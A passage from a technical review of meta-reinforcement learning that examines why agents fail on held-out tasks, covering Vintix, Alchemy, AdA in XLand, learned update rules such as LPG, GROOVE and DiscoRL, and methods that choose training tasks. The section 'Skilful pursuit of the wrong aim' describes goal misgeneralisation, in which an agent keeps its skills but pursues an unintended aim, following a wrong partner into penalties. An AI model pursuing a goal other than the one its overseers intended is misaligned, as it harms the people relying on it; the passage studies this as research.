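### Larger agents on held-out environments

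Some more recent attempts at these tests use memory-based transformer agents trained on recordings from many environments. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter network on 87 tasks from four domains, including the 45 kinds of training task in ML45. Each recording starts with random actions and gradually shifts to those of a skilled demonstrator. By learning to predict the next action, the network also learns to improve from one episode to the next.

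On its training tasks, Vintix started with an empty context and improved to nearly the demonstrators' level. It also came close to that level on simulated robots with unfamiliar gravity and viscosity, though it needed more episodes. But it mostly failed on significantly new tasks, such as the five held-out kinds in ML45 and the held-out tasks for a pair of robot hands. Since the same frozen network faced both shifts, this is the clearest contrast within a single agent between changed physics and new kinds of task.

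Its successor did much better. In *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), the network has 928 million parameters and trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, with another 46 tasks held out. It learned in a different way, by predicting what the demonstrator would do in a given situation when shown other steps from the same task in random order. The researchers scored it on a scale where 0% is a random policy and 100% is the demonstrator. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, it achieved these scores on held-out tasks:

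| Domain | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% |
| ControlGym (control problems) | 100% |
| SinerGym (building control) | 92% |
| CityLearn (energy management) | 78% |

Polubarov and colleagues report a 63% improvement in scaled return over the first Vintix on ML45's held-out kinds of task. Both agents had demonstrations in their context, and both were trained on the same number of Meta-World tasks and the same number of recorded Meta-World episodes. The improvement must have come from something else, such as the new training method, the larger network, the data from other domains or a change in how the researchers handled goal positions. This is some evidence against the idea that the design of the training tasks matters most, though one of those possible causes is itself a change in the training tasks.

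These scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they might seem. An agent given 25 expert demonstrations of opening a drawer can use what they show, without having to discover that drawers slide. UNICORN's sparse-reward tests showed how much performance can drop when an agent has to collect the data itself. Some of the 46 held-out tasks also aren't new in kind. In the MuJoCo domain, for instance, the simulated robots differ from those in the training tasks only in physical parameters.

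These scores are measured relative to a demonstrator. Polubarov and colleagues used better demonstrators on Meta-World than some earlier work did, so the same behaviour now earns a lower percentage. They also kept each goal fixed across episodes, whereas earlier recordings moved it at every reset. None of these figures can be compared with the 2019 table, which reports success rates.

### When the actions themselves change

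Vintix II has a separate input and output module for each group of tasks that share a format. A robot with an unfamiliar set of controls would have no module, so its experiments don't test a change of format. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which agents generalised to sets of discrete actions with a different size, order or meaning. It also describes a harder case, where the controls change while the agent is using them. The agent's context then contains actions whose meaning has changed, and a benchmark that switches only rewards or tasks would miss the resulting failures.

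Experiments with predictive models give some idea of how context helps with unfamiliar rules. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a network to predict the results of actions in grid worlds that each had one special mechanism, then froze it and tested it on worlds that combined two mechanisms in new pairs. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with a context size of 256. When the researchers shifted the actions in the context so that they no longer matched their outcomes, accuracy reached only 40.2%, and a planner that used the model succeeded no more often than it did with no context. The network was evidently learning from the context what each action did, which an agent with new controls would also need to do.

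A new combination of familiar mechanisms is still easier than a new mechanism. The researchers also tried an unfamiliar rule in which a gate blocks horizontal movement in certain rows. Context raised the average accuracy over all moves, but this average hides a failure on the only new part of the task. Accuracy fell on the moves that the gate should have blocked, because the network often predicted that the mover would pass straight through.

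### Alchemy: failure without a shift

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a game whose hidden structure is complicated but fully known to the experimenters. Each episode has ten trials. In each trial, the player has three stones and twelve potions, and dips the stones into potions to raise their value before dropping them into a cauldron. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The potions' effects and the value of each stone appearance stay the same throughout an episode, but the game draws a new "chemistry" for the next one from 167,424 possibilities.

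Some rules hold in every chemistry, and a meta-learned agent should learn them. Potions come in opposite pairs, so if the red one makes a stone larger, the green one makes it smaller. Stones can have only eight appearances in an episode. These appearances form the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along the edges in one direction, though some edges may be missing. A player who knows these rules can work out most of the chemistry from a few experiments.

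Wang and colleagues trained two memory-based agents, IMPALA and VMPO, tested them on 1,000 episodes, and compared them with three hand-written players. The oracle has access to the chemistry, the ideal observer tracks every chemistry that remains possible, and the random heuristic dips stones in potions at random until a stone is worth 15 points.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
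| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

VMPO closed only about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. Distribution shift cannot explain this, because the test episodes came from the same generator as the training episodes. A shortage of training tasks is also unlikely to explain it, since the agents played 4.4 million training episodes, about 26 for every possible chemistry, and those on the symbolic version played a billion.

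The symbolic version replaces the 3D scene with a list of the stones and potions, and the agent names a stone and where to put it. VMPO did no better there, so neither vision nor motor control can be the whole problem. Its actions revealed the chemistry quite effectively, so in Ajay and colleagues' terms, the mechanism that finds informative experience worked, but the one that uses it didn't. The ideal observer needed fewer potions by the last trial than in the first, while VMPO used as many as before. VMPO's choices also looked more like those of a player who doesn't know that potions come in opposite pairs.

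Wang and colleagues then trained and tested agents with extra information to find out why they performed poorly. In the symbolic game, telling the agent the chemistry brought it close to the ideal observer. In the 3D game, the same information helped much less, and adding a symbolic description of the scene to the images had no effect on its own. Providing both raised the score to nearly the level reached in the symbolic game. An experimenter who had tried only the symbolic description would have wrongly ruled out perception as a cause.

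The most informative change was to make the agent also predict, during training, how many stones and potions of each type were present. In the symbolic game, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's, even though the agent received nothing extra at test time. The training distribution had not changed, so the original agent's failure came from the way it learned.

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on a text version of Alchemy without training them on it. In a revision of the paper with models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the random heuristic and o4-mini beat it by less, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o did not beat it. None of the models improved significantly after the first trial, though Gemini apparently had less room to improve because it already did well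 in that trial. When asked to summarise their observations after each trial, all but o4-mini improved over the episode.

A model with no practice at the game did better relative to the heuristic than agents trained on millions of episodes of it, but the two also differ in almost every other way, including network size and how much general knowledge they start with. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that agents learn best on their training distribution. The models' training data may also have included text about Alchemy, which had been public for years. The agent with the added prediction task is a fairer example of matched training, and it came close to the best possible score.

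### Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim

An agent can also fail on a new task while keeping all its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes each episode, and the agent isn't told it. The agent gains reward for each correct visit, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the rewards it has received. In training, an expert partner sometimes visits the spheres in the right order and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the route and continue alone, which usually gave it the right order at the first attempt.

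At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always takes a wrong order. The agent kept following it, accumulating penalties, and scored far below a random policy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it even remembers an incorrect route and repeats it after its guide has gone.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with a second test, in which they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent then got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call the first failure goal misgeneralisation and the second capability misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent's behaviour fits some other aim, but it still has the abilities the intended task requires or can regain them with a little tuning. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so the network need not represent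 a goal internally.

The theory of memory-based agents offers a simple explanation of why this can happen. All the partners in training were reliable, so "follow the partner" and "follow the partner as long as that earns reward" were equally rewarded. Meta-training therefore did not favour the second rule, much as it did not favour the safer way of breaking ties in the two-armed bandit. The spheres, the rewards and the map were all familiar, and only the other player's behaviour changed. By most measures that is a smaller shift than the one from a door to a drawer, yet the agent did worse than if it had stood still.

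The two kinds of failure need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Improving the model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the agent's learned idea of reward is wrong, it also helps the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. Sharper vision or better navigation would only make the sphere agent follow the bad partner more closely. Shah and colleagues pass on the original researchers' suggestion to train the agent with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

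Success rates don't distinguish these failures. On Meta-World, an arm stuck against the table and an arm that competently closed a drawer it was supposed to open would both score zero. Watching the agent, or recording how much reward it loses, would show the difference.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes could explain a low score on a new kind of task, often in combination. Researchers can test for most of them by changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed.

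| Suspected cause | What to try | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | Test on new positions within the training kinds | The agent already does badly |
| Poor perception | Add a simple description of the scene | The score rises |
| Failure to identify the task | Tell the agent the hidden facts | The score rises |
| Poor exploration | Supply good recordings of the test task | The score rises |
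| No training on this kind of task | Train a second agent on it as well | The second agent does much better |

The survey of in-context reinforcement learning also suggests checking the predictions of agents that predict what will happen next. If an agent has seen the new rules at work but still predicts outcomes under the old ones, it has failed to adapt its beliefs, however it acts.

The last comparison in the table is the most relevant to the 2018 claim, but the standard ML10 and ML45 tests don't include it because they always hold out the same five kinds. A researcher could divide Meta-World's 50 kinds into ten groups of five and train ten agents, each with a different group held out. Every kind would be new to one agent and familiar to nine, so its difficulty would no longer distort the comparison. McLean and colleagues report that a multi-task run on all 50 kinds takes about 25 hours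 on one graphics processor. If meta-training takes about as long, ten runs would take ten or eleven days, not counting repeats with different random seeds.

Even this would not show why an agent does worse on drawers when drawers are missing from its training. Drawers may lie outside the training distribution, or 45 kinds of task may be too few for the agent to learn what robot-arm tasks have in common. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the test tasks fixed and change the number and variety of the training tasks.

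## Experiments that vary the training tasks

The most direct test of the 2018 claim is to train copies of the same agent on different sets of tasks and evaluate them all on the same test tasks, so that test difficulty can't explain differences in their scores. If task design has replaced much of the work of algorithm design, the scores should depend heavily on the training tasks.

Researchers can vary the number of training tasks, their variety, or what they require of the agent. These factors are hard to separate because a larger set of tasks is usually also more varied. The total amount of training should also stay the same, so that an agent with more tasks spends less time on each. Few experiments change one factor at a time and keep total training fixed, partly because every comparison needs at least two full runs of meta-training. The most informative experiments test a large memory-based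 agent from DeepMind and several learned update rules.

### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) trained a memory-based agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in a simulated 3D environment called XLand 2.0. Each task combines a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and some rules). In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. A wrong pair disappears. The agent doesn't know the rules and gets a reward only while it meets the goal. The rule system borrows from Alchemy, the potion game in which earlier agents did little better than a random heuristic.

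A program can generate more than 10⁴⁰ such tasks. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. During meta-training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. The main single-player version trained for 100 billion steps, which took about five weeks, including a week to train a smaller "teacher" agent.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 newly generated tasks and 30 that they designed by hand. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players who had first practised on 23 XLand tasks. Each score measures AdA's reward in its last attempt relative to the reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks, so it is closer to a measure of regret than a raw return is.

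### More tasks from the same generator

Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training tasks by training agents on two pools. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. The larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially on the tasks where agents scored lowest. Agents with a 75-million-parameter Transformer gained more from the larger pool than agents with a 23-million-parameter one, which suggests that larger networks overfit a small pool more easily.

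A likely explanation for the agent overfitting the smaller pool of 200 million tasks is that the same worlds and games kept returning in new combinations. The agent can't have memorised the whole pool, because it repeated each training task 30 times, for at least 75 steps each time, so 25 billion steps covered at most 11 million tasks, or less than 6% of the pool. The number of distinct worlds and games is therefore probably a better measure of variety than the number of tasks.

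This experiment measures how many samples an agent needs from a broad distribution. It doesn't test distribution shift, because the same generator produced both pools and the test tasks.

A second comparison changed the content of the tasks. One pool again had 4,000 worlds, with varied terrain, and the other had a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. Both had 50,000 games. Performance kept improving up to at least 75 million Transformer parameters with varied terrain, but in the empty room, networks with more than 42 million did worse than smaller ones. However, the agents had different teachers, and each was tested on tasks like those it had trained on. The result is therefore better evidence about when a larger network helps than about transfer from simple tasks to complex ones.

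### Choosing tasks from the pool

Most randomly generated XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so Bauer and colleagues tried two automatic curricula. The simpler one runs the agent and a player that does nothing ten times each on a candidate task. It discards the task if the inactive player scores well, if the agent usually succeeds, or if the agent's results barely differ from the inactive player's. The other, prioritised level replay, trains the agent on tasks from an archive of the 1,000 on which its predictions of future reward were least accurate during its last attempt.

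Both curricula worked much better than uniform sampling, and prioritised level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many attempts. The tasks in the archive became more complex as the agent improved.

These results fit poorly with a simple reading of the 2018 claim. The test tasks came from the same generator as the uniformly sampled training tasks, so the agent without a curriculum had the closest match between training and testing, yet it did worst. The theory of Bayes-optimal agents doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training finds the best possible solution, and AdA was still improving after five weeks. When training stops short of the optimum, an agent can benefit from practising tasks in different proportions from those it will face later.

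### What memory and size contributed

Bauer and colleagues also kept the tasks fixed and changed the agent, which evidently needed a suitable memory as well as the right tasks. With the pool of 25 billion tasks, an agent with an ordinary recurrent memory could not adapt. Adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network look up particular moments from its past, recovered most of a Transformer's performance.

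Larger networks did better after the same number of training steps, and the difference grew with the number of attempts at test time. However, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It did better when both spent the first four billion steps partly imitating a small trained teacher. Larger networks also required more computation per step, and when Bauer and colleagues gave every network the same total computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters.

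The benefit of memory also depended on the training tasks. Agents trained with at most six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts, while those trained with up to 24 could continue adapting for more than 30 minutes. Quadrupling the span of the memory without allowing more training attempts didn't help, because the agent had never needed experience from so long ago. The agent did better with both changes than with more attempts alone.

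### Where AdA still failed

In a hand-designed task called Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which human players could do but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that XLand tasks very rarely require using one object to move another, so AdA's failure is plausibly an out-of-distribution one.

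Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because a copy of the agent fine-tuned on the hand-designed tasks also failed at Spacer Tool. The copy may never have found the solution by chance and so never received a reward to learn from, as happened to MAML in sparse navigation.

A human demonstration in the first attempt didn't help AdA with Spacer Tool either, but it did help in a much easier task, in which the agent has to walk to a yellow cube on the right. Without a demonstration, AdA tended to walk to a black cube on the left, which suggests that training had given it a preference for black cubes or for going left. After one demonstration, it usually walked to the yellow cube. New evidence in memory could correct a mistaken expectation but couldn't supply a missing skill, much as Genewein and colleagues' theory of prefixes would predict.

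### From toy problems to Atari

Learned update rules allow a harder test of transfer because researchers can train them on one kind of environment and test them on a completely different kind. In 2020, Oh and colleagues introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the rule that transferred from toy environments to Atari. An agent trained by LPG outputs its action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. LPG uses these numbers, the rewards, the ends of episodes and the probability of each chosen action to calculate how the agent should change its outputs. During meta-training, the 30 numbers came to carry information about future rewards.

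Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments. Ten were small grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid. In the other five, called delayed chains, the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end of the episode. Agents trained by LPG beat those trained by A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the toy environments. On Atari, the LPG agents exceeded human scores in 14 games but were weaker than the A2C agents overall. Since A2C was tested on the same games, their greater difficulty alone can't explain this reversal. The reversal fits the claim that a meta-learner does best on its training distribution.

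Oh and colleagues found that transfer to Atari improved as they added toy environments, and that the delayed chains helped considerably. They suggested that research might move from inventing algorithms to "building a proper set of environments", which closely resembles the 2018 claim. But they compared only three sets of environments, and the larger sets also contained different kinds of task, so the improvement could have come from the number of environments or from their content.

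Learned rules other than LPG have transferred from simple tasks to Atari. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary search over formulas for the loss function, starting from DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that learns the value of each action. The search produced two rules that did well on other simple tasks and on Atari games.

### Five handcrafted levels against 64 random ones

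Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, separated the effect of the number of training tasks from the effect of their content. They kept LPG as the learned rule, trained it on different collections of grid worlds, and used each resulting rule to train new agents on Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games.

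They first drew random collections of levels from one generator, so that only the number of levels changed systematically. Performance rose significantly with the number of levels, both overall and on three of the four games. They then trained LPG on levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand to involve chance and delayed rewards. Training on five of these levels gave better results than training on 64 random ones.

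This result is the clearest evidence in the section that task design matters, because the learning method was the same and the better collection of tasks was less than a tenth the size of the other. It also agrees with Liu's suggestion that adding tasks of little relevance to the target may not help. The random generator rarely produces challenging levels, such as mazes with a long path to the reward, so these levels resemble Ajay and colleagues' rare goals.

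Jackson and colleagues then looked for a way to find useful levels without designing them by hand. For each level, they trained one agent with A2C and another with the learned rule, and calculated

$$\text{algorithmic regret} = R_{\text{A2C}} - R_{\text{learned rule}}$$

where R is the agent's return at the end of training. A high value means that an ordinary algorithm can learn the level in the available time but the learned rule can't yet, so the level is both feasible and instructive. A level on which both agents fail scores zero.

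One experiment ranked 10,000 unseen levels by regret and trained a new rule on the highest-scoring ones. This rule did better than rules trained on the same number of random or handcrafted levels. Its advantage over random levels shrank as the collections grew, partly because larger collections had to include levels with lower regret.

The full method, GROOVE, repeats the selection throughout meta-training. On unseen grid worlds, LPG without selection scored below 75% of A2C's return on almost three times as many levels as GROOVE. On Atari, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 games, lower on 17 and the same on one. Both remained behind the best hand-designed algorithms.

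Measuring regret against a perfect policy instead of A2C gave worse results on all four Min-Atar games. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because a perfect policy doesn't have to be learned, so the comparison favours levels that are unreasonably hard to learn. GROOVE therefore removes the need to design levels by hand but still depends on human knowledge of algorithms, since A2C helps determine which levels the rule trains on.

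### DiscoRL and the effect of more games

DiscoRL (*Nature*, 2025) replaced toy environments with full games. Oh and colleagues trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on a broader set. The table shows how the environments changed from LPG onwards. GREMLIN applies DiscoRL's training procedure to 16 randomly generated games.

| Rule | Environments used to learn the rule | Unfamiliar environments used to test it |
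|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy environments | Atari |
| GROOVE | Selected grid worlds | Min-Atar, Atari |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| GREMLIN | 16 generated games | Four more generated games, six human-designed tasks |

Disco103 was trained on ProcGen (a set of games with generated levels) and DMLab-30 (a set of 3D tasks), but Disco57 was not, so any improvement on them would mostly reflect that training. Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) are fairer tests of whether a broader training set improves transfer, because neither Disco57 nor Disco103 was trained on them.

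Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. They also report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the total amount of experience. This supports training on more environments but doesn't isolate their effect, because extra experience alone might explain part of the improvement.

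In each game that Gaspard generated for GREMLIN, a random neural network determines what happens after each action. Half of the reward depends on matching a random strategy's actions, and half on a random score for the next state. On four generated games that GREMLIN hadn't trained on, new agents closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Results on human-designed tasks were much weaker. For each learned rule, the table shows how much of the gap between an untrained rule and DQN it closed.

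| Task | GREMLIN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 65% | 96% |
| LunarLander | 62% | 75% |
| Breakout | 27% | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 19% | 47% |
| Qbert | 49% | 287% |
| Seaquest | 37% | 117% |

GREMLIN generalised well to new games from its own generator but only partly to other kinds of task. Its results don't show that random games are worse for training, because Disco103 also used far more computation. Disco57 alone took about 34 billion steps to reach its best reported version, compared with 225 million for GREMLIN.

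Disco103 scored poorly on Breakout even though its meta-training included Atari games. The agents in meta-training were large networks that learned from images for at least 20 million steps, whereas Gaspard's agents were small, read the game's memory instead of its images and trained for only four million steps. For a learned update rule, the agent being trained is part of the task, so a familiar game can still involve a substantial shift.

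*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also reports mixed results for Disco103 on small problems. Disco103 scored higher than DQN in a ball-catching task without separate episodes (0.94 versus 0.77) but lower in a tracking task (0.73 versus 0.96). On DeepSea, where the agent must find a distant reward, Disco103 solved a 12-step version in 12 of 15 runs, while DQN and A2C each solved it in 11. None of the three was reliable on longer versions. Disco103 transferred to all these problems to some extent, but it had no consistent advantage over hand-designed algorithms.

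### Why an update rule may transfer further

Update rules transfer so far partly because only the agent receives the raw observations. LPG's inputs don't include these observations or the identity of the action taken, so it can't memorise a map or learn that goals tend to be on the left. A memory-based agent can learn such regularities, which help it on familiar tasks but mislead it on others.

The inputs of an update rule can still shift, for example when a new game's rewards are a thousand times larger than usual. Luo found that the update rule Disco103 worked with rewards between a thousandth and a thousand times their normal size in a simple catching game. Disco103 has its own memory, which it carries from one update to the next. When Luo reset this memory after every update, the rule no longer worked well with the smaller rewards. So even an update rule may depend on adapting through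 memory.

This wider transfer comes with slower learning. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, and 13 attempts at a task take it less than nine minutes. DiscoRL's training agents had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, which would take between one and ten months at AdA's pace. With GREMLIN's rule, agents almost never solved Acrobot after 500,000 steps, but four out of five solved it after four million.

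### Which gains came from the tasks

Jackson and colleagues provide the best evidence that task design matters for update rules, because they changed the training levels without changing LPG's network. But LPG required a lot of algorithm design. Oh and colleagues found that meta-training tended to be very unstable unless they added several stabilising terms and adjusted the learning rate separately for each environment. People still have to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand when they use LPG in a new environment.

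*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of meta-learning the same parts of an algorithm. Training a second network to imitate a learned algorithm sometimes improved performance without further experience in the environments. Language models could also find effective algorithms after relatively few trials if they started from a good one. Both results show that meta-learning can be improved without new training tasks.

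In AdA, the contributions of tasks and architecture depend on each other. The larger task pool helped the larger network more, and a longer memory was useful only after training with more attempts. A plain recurrent network didn't adapt even with 25 billion tasks available. These results are more consistent with the 2018 paper's more careful claim that meta-learning offloads *some* of the design burden than with the idea that task design replaces algorithm design.

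Creating XLand's tasks took considerable work. Its designers had to write a language for goals and rules, include misleading rules, and filter out tasks from which the agent learned nothing. Training on a broader range of tasks also takes longer, as the theory of searching for an unknown goal suggests. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduces a faster grid-world counterpart to XLand, describes the need for thousands of different tasks and much more pre-training as a major limitation of memory-based meta-learning.

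Much of the benefit of a broader training distribution comes from bringing more test tasks into it. That is the natural explanation for AdA's success on generated tasks, and for any improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 on ProcGen. It can't fully explain GROOVE's results, because better grid-world training levels improved transfer to Atari games, which were still outside the training distribution.

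Even so, Atari may be more familiar to an update rule than it looks. If the rule was trained on tasks with delayed rewards, randomness and long episodes, an Atari game may pose a familiar learning problem in an unfamiliar setting. This would explain why five carefully chosen levels could beat 64 random ones, and perhaps why GREMLIN struggled. All of its games lasted 128 steps and gave informative rewards throughout, while Acrobot requires an agent to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. Designers who want a rule to transfer widely should probably vary what makes the games hard to learn more than how they look. Gaspard also proposes comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones over the same number of training steps, which would separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training.

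## Tests of methods that choose or generate training tasks

An algorithm could do some of the work of designing training tasks. GROOVE does this for learned update rules by picking levels where an ordinary algorithm still learns better than the learned rule. Similar methods exist for agents such as MAML, RL² and VariBAD. Some generate reward functions, some pick useful tasks from a set that people have written, and others focus training on the tasks where the agent does worst. In each case, people still have to specify something about future tasks, such as a range of speeds or a simulated body.

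### Rewards without a designer

Gupta and colleagues tried to do without hand-written training tasks altogether. Their agent gets a simulated body but no rewards during meta-training, and has to prepare for whatever reward function a user supplies later. The method has three steps:

1. An algorithm called DIAYN trains a policy that receives a random label z along with the state. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the label from the states that the policy visits. The policy earns more when the prediction is right, so different labels come to produce different behaviour, or "skills".
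2. The researchers discard the policy and keep the discriminator D. Each label now defines a task with the reward log D(z | s), which is highest in states typical of that skill.
3. MAML meta-trains on these tasks as if a person had written them.

The reason for using skills is that uniform training goals minimise the worst-case regret in simple search tasks. DIAYN belongs to a family of algorithms that maximise the mutual information between labels and states. For the final state s_T of an episode, this is

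$$I(s_T; z) = H(s_T) - H(s_T \mid z)$$

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is largest when the final states are spread evenly over all possible states, and the second is zero when each label always leads to the same state. With four states and four labels, the maximum is 2 bits, with one label for each state. Drawing labels at random then amounts to drawing goals uniformly. But the experiments used only 20 labels for an ant whose observations contain 111 numbers, so the tasks can't have covered its possible states evenly.

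Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a point and an ant that had to reach goals, and on a cheetah that had to run at target speeds. In all three cases, the meta-trained agent learned new tasks faster than an agent trained from scratch. It also beat an agent that fine-tuned the best DIAYN skill, so having a ready-made skill doesn't explain the whole benefit.

Agents trained on well-chosen handcrafted tasks had a faster start. On the point task, their lead was gone after 100 steps of learning. The cheetah's lead also vanished quickly, but the ant's lasted. This fits the 2018 claim fairly well, because a fast start is the main reason to use meta-learning.

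Misspecified handcrafted tasks often gave worse results than the generated ones, as with the cheetah speeds mentioned earlier. Gupta and colleagues don't give the ranges of the misspecified tasks, so we can't tell how accurate a designer has to be to beat DIAYN. Many of the generated tasks involved jumping or falling over, which had nothing to do with the tests.

A cruder version of the method skips DIAYN and uses a discriminator with random weights. Its rewards are arbitrary, but the point and ant agents still learned faster than from scratch, so much of the benefit seems to come from practising many different rewards with the same body. This also explains why the dynamics must stay fixed. If the ant's legs became heavier, its practice would no longer match its body. People also choose the observations, which determine what the discriminator can treat as a different skill.

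### Choosing among existing tasks

Two earlier methods try to choose better among tasks that people have written. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mehta, Deleu and colleagues first examined how sensitive MAML is to the range of its training tasks. In each task, a point had to reach a goal whose two coordinates normally lie between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained agents on several ranges of goals and tested them all on goals with coordinates from −2 to 2.

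| Range of training coordinates | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

MAML usually failed to learn when trained on the widest range, even though that range covered every test goal and a simple reading of the 2018 claim would predict the best results there. The training settings came from earlier work that used the standard range, and they may not have suited the wider ones. As with the curricula for AdA, training on tasks that match the test distribution helps little if the agent can't learn from them.

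Mehta and colleagues then introduced Meta-ADR, in which several small policies propose training tasks. MAML adapts to each task, and a discriminator learns to distinguish episodes recorded before the adaptation from those recorded after. The policies receive more reward for tasks on which the discriminator recognises the later episodes, and a further term keeps their proposals varied. Meta-ADR made MAML more stable on the point task and improved its results inside and outside the training range. It made little difference for an ant trained on coordinates from −3 to 3 and tested on goals out to 7. Meta-ADR proposes tasks only within a range set by a person.

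Their results with a humanoid robot show how noisy such comparisons can be. For a target direction of 300°, agents trained on directions from 300° to 360° scored 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 48. Agents trained on 0° to 60° scored 126, with a standard deviation of 101. With five runs each, these scores provide almost no evidence about whether matched training helped.

Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020), in *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, select tasks before meta-training. They first train a separate policy to solve each candidate task. They keep a task if its policy differs enough from the policies of the tasks already selected and the task is relevant to at least one of five validation tasks. To check relevance, they briefly train the candidate's policy on the validation task and see whether its choices of action become more certain.

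The tests of this task-selection method used RL² or MAML in six domains, including pole balancing, mazes, running robots and household energy use. Each domain had between 24 and 60 candidate tasks. Agents trained on the selected tasks did better than agents trained on all the candidates, on random subsets or on the validation tasks. In some domains, training on all the candidates was not significantly better than training on just the five validation tasks.

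This supports the view that the relevance of training tasks matters more than their number. However, the validation tasks came from the target distribution, and a designer who can draw five such tasks already knows a good deal about what the agent will face. In two domains, the researchers also set the threshold for "different enough" by comparing scores on test tasks, which may have slightly inflated the method's results there.

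### Searching for the hardest task

If nobody knows which tasks will come up, one option is to limit the damage from the worst one. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a learned model of the environment's dynamics. Their method, AdMRL, solves

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\,\big[\,J^*(\psi)-J(\pi_{\phi,\psi},\psi)\,\big]$$

Here ψ is a list of task parameters, such as target velocities, and φ is the model's weights. J* is the best possible return on the task, and π is the policy that would be best if the model were accurate. The expression in brackets is therefore the agent's regret on task ψ in the real environment.

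AdMRL alternates between learning a task and choosing the next one. It first trains a policy for the current task inside the model, then collects real experience and improves both the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal. It then compares the policies from before and after this improvement to find which change in the task parameters would increase the regret, and moves the task in that direction. If the new task would fall outside the permitted range, AdMRL moves it back to the edge of the range.

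In the test outside the training range, a simulated ant had to match a two-dimensional target velocity. Each component lay between −3 and 3 in training, and the test targets lay on the edge of the square from −5 to 5. After 6,000 steps of experience on each test task, AdMRL had lower regret than two versions of the same method that drew training tasks at random, one from a uniform distribution and the other from a normal distribution. AdMRL's model was also more accurate on the test tasks.

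AdMRL quickly began choosing tasks at the edge of the training square, where regret was high. Random sampling from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, as in the experiment, gives only about a 9% chance that either component exceeds 2 in absolute value, so an agent with 20 training tasks would meet about two such tasks. Random sampling is a weak baseline here, and Lin and colleagues didn't include MAML or PEARL in the test outside the range.

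Inside the training range, AdMRL did better than MAML and PEARL with far less training experience. It needed 0.4 or 0.8 million steps, against 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML. But AdMRL is given the reward function of each test task, while MAML and PEARL must infer it from experience. AdMRL therefore avoids the problem of identifying the task, a likely cause of many failures outside the training range.

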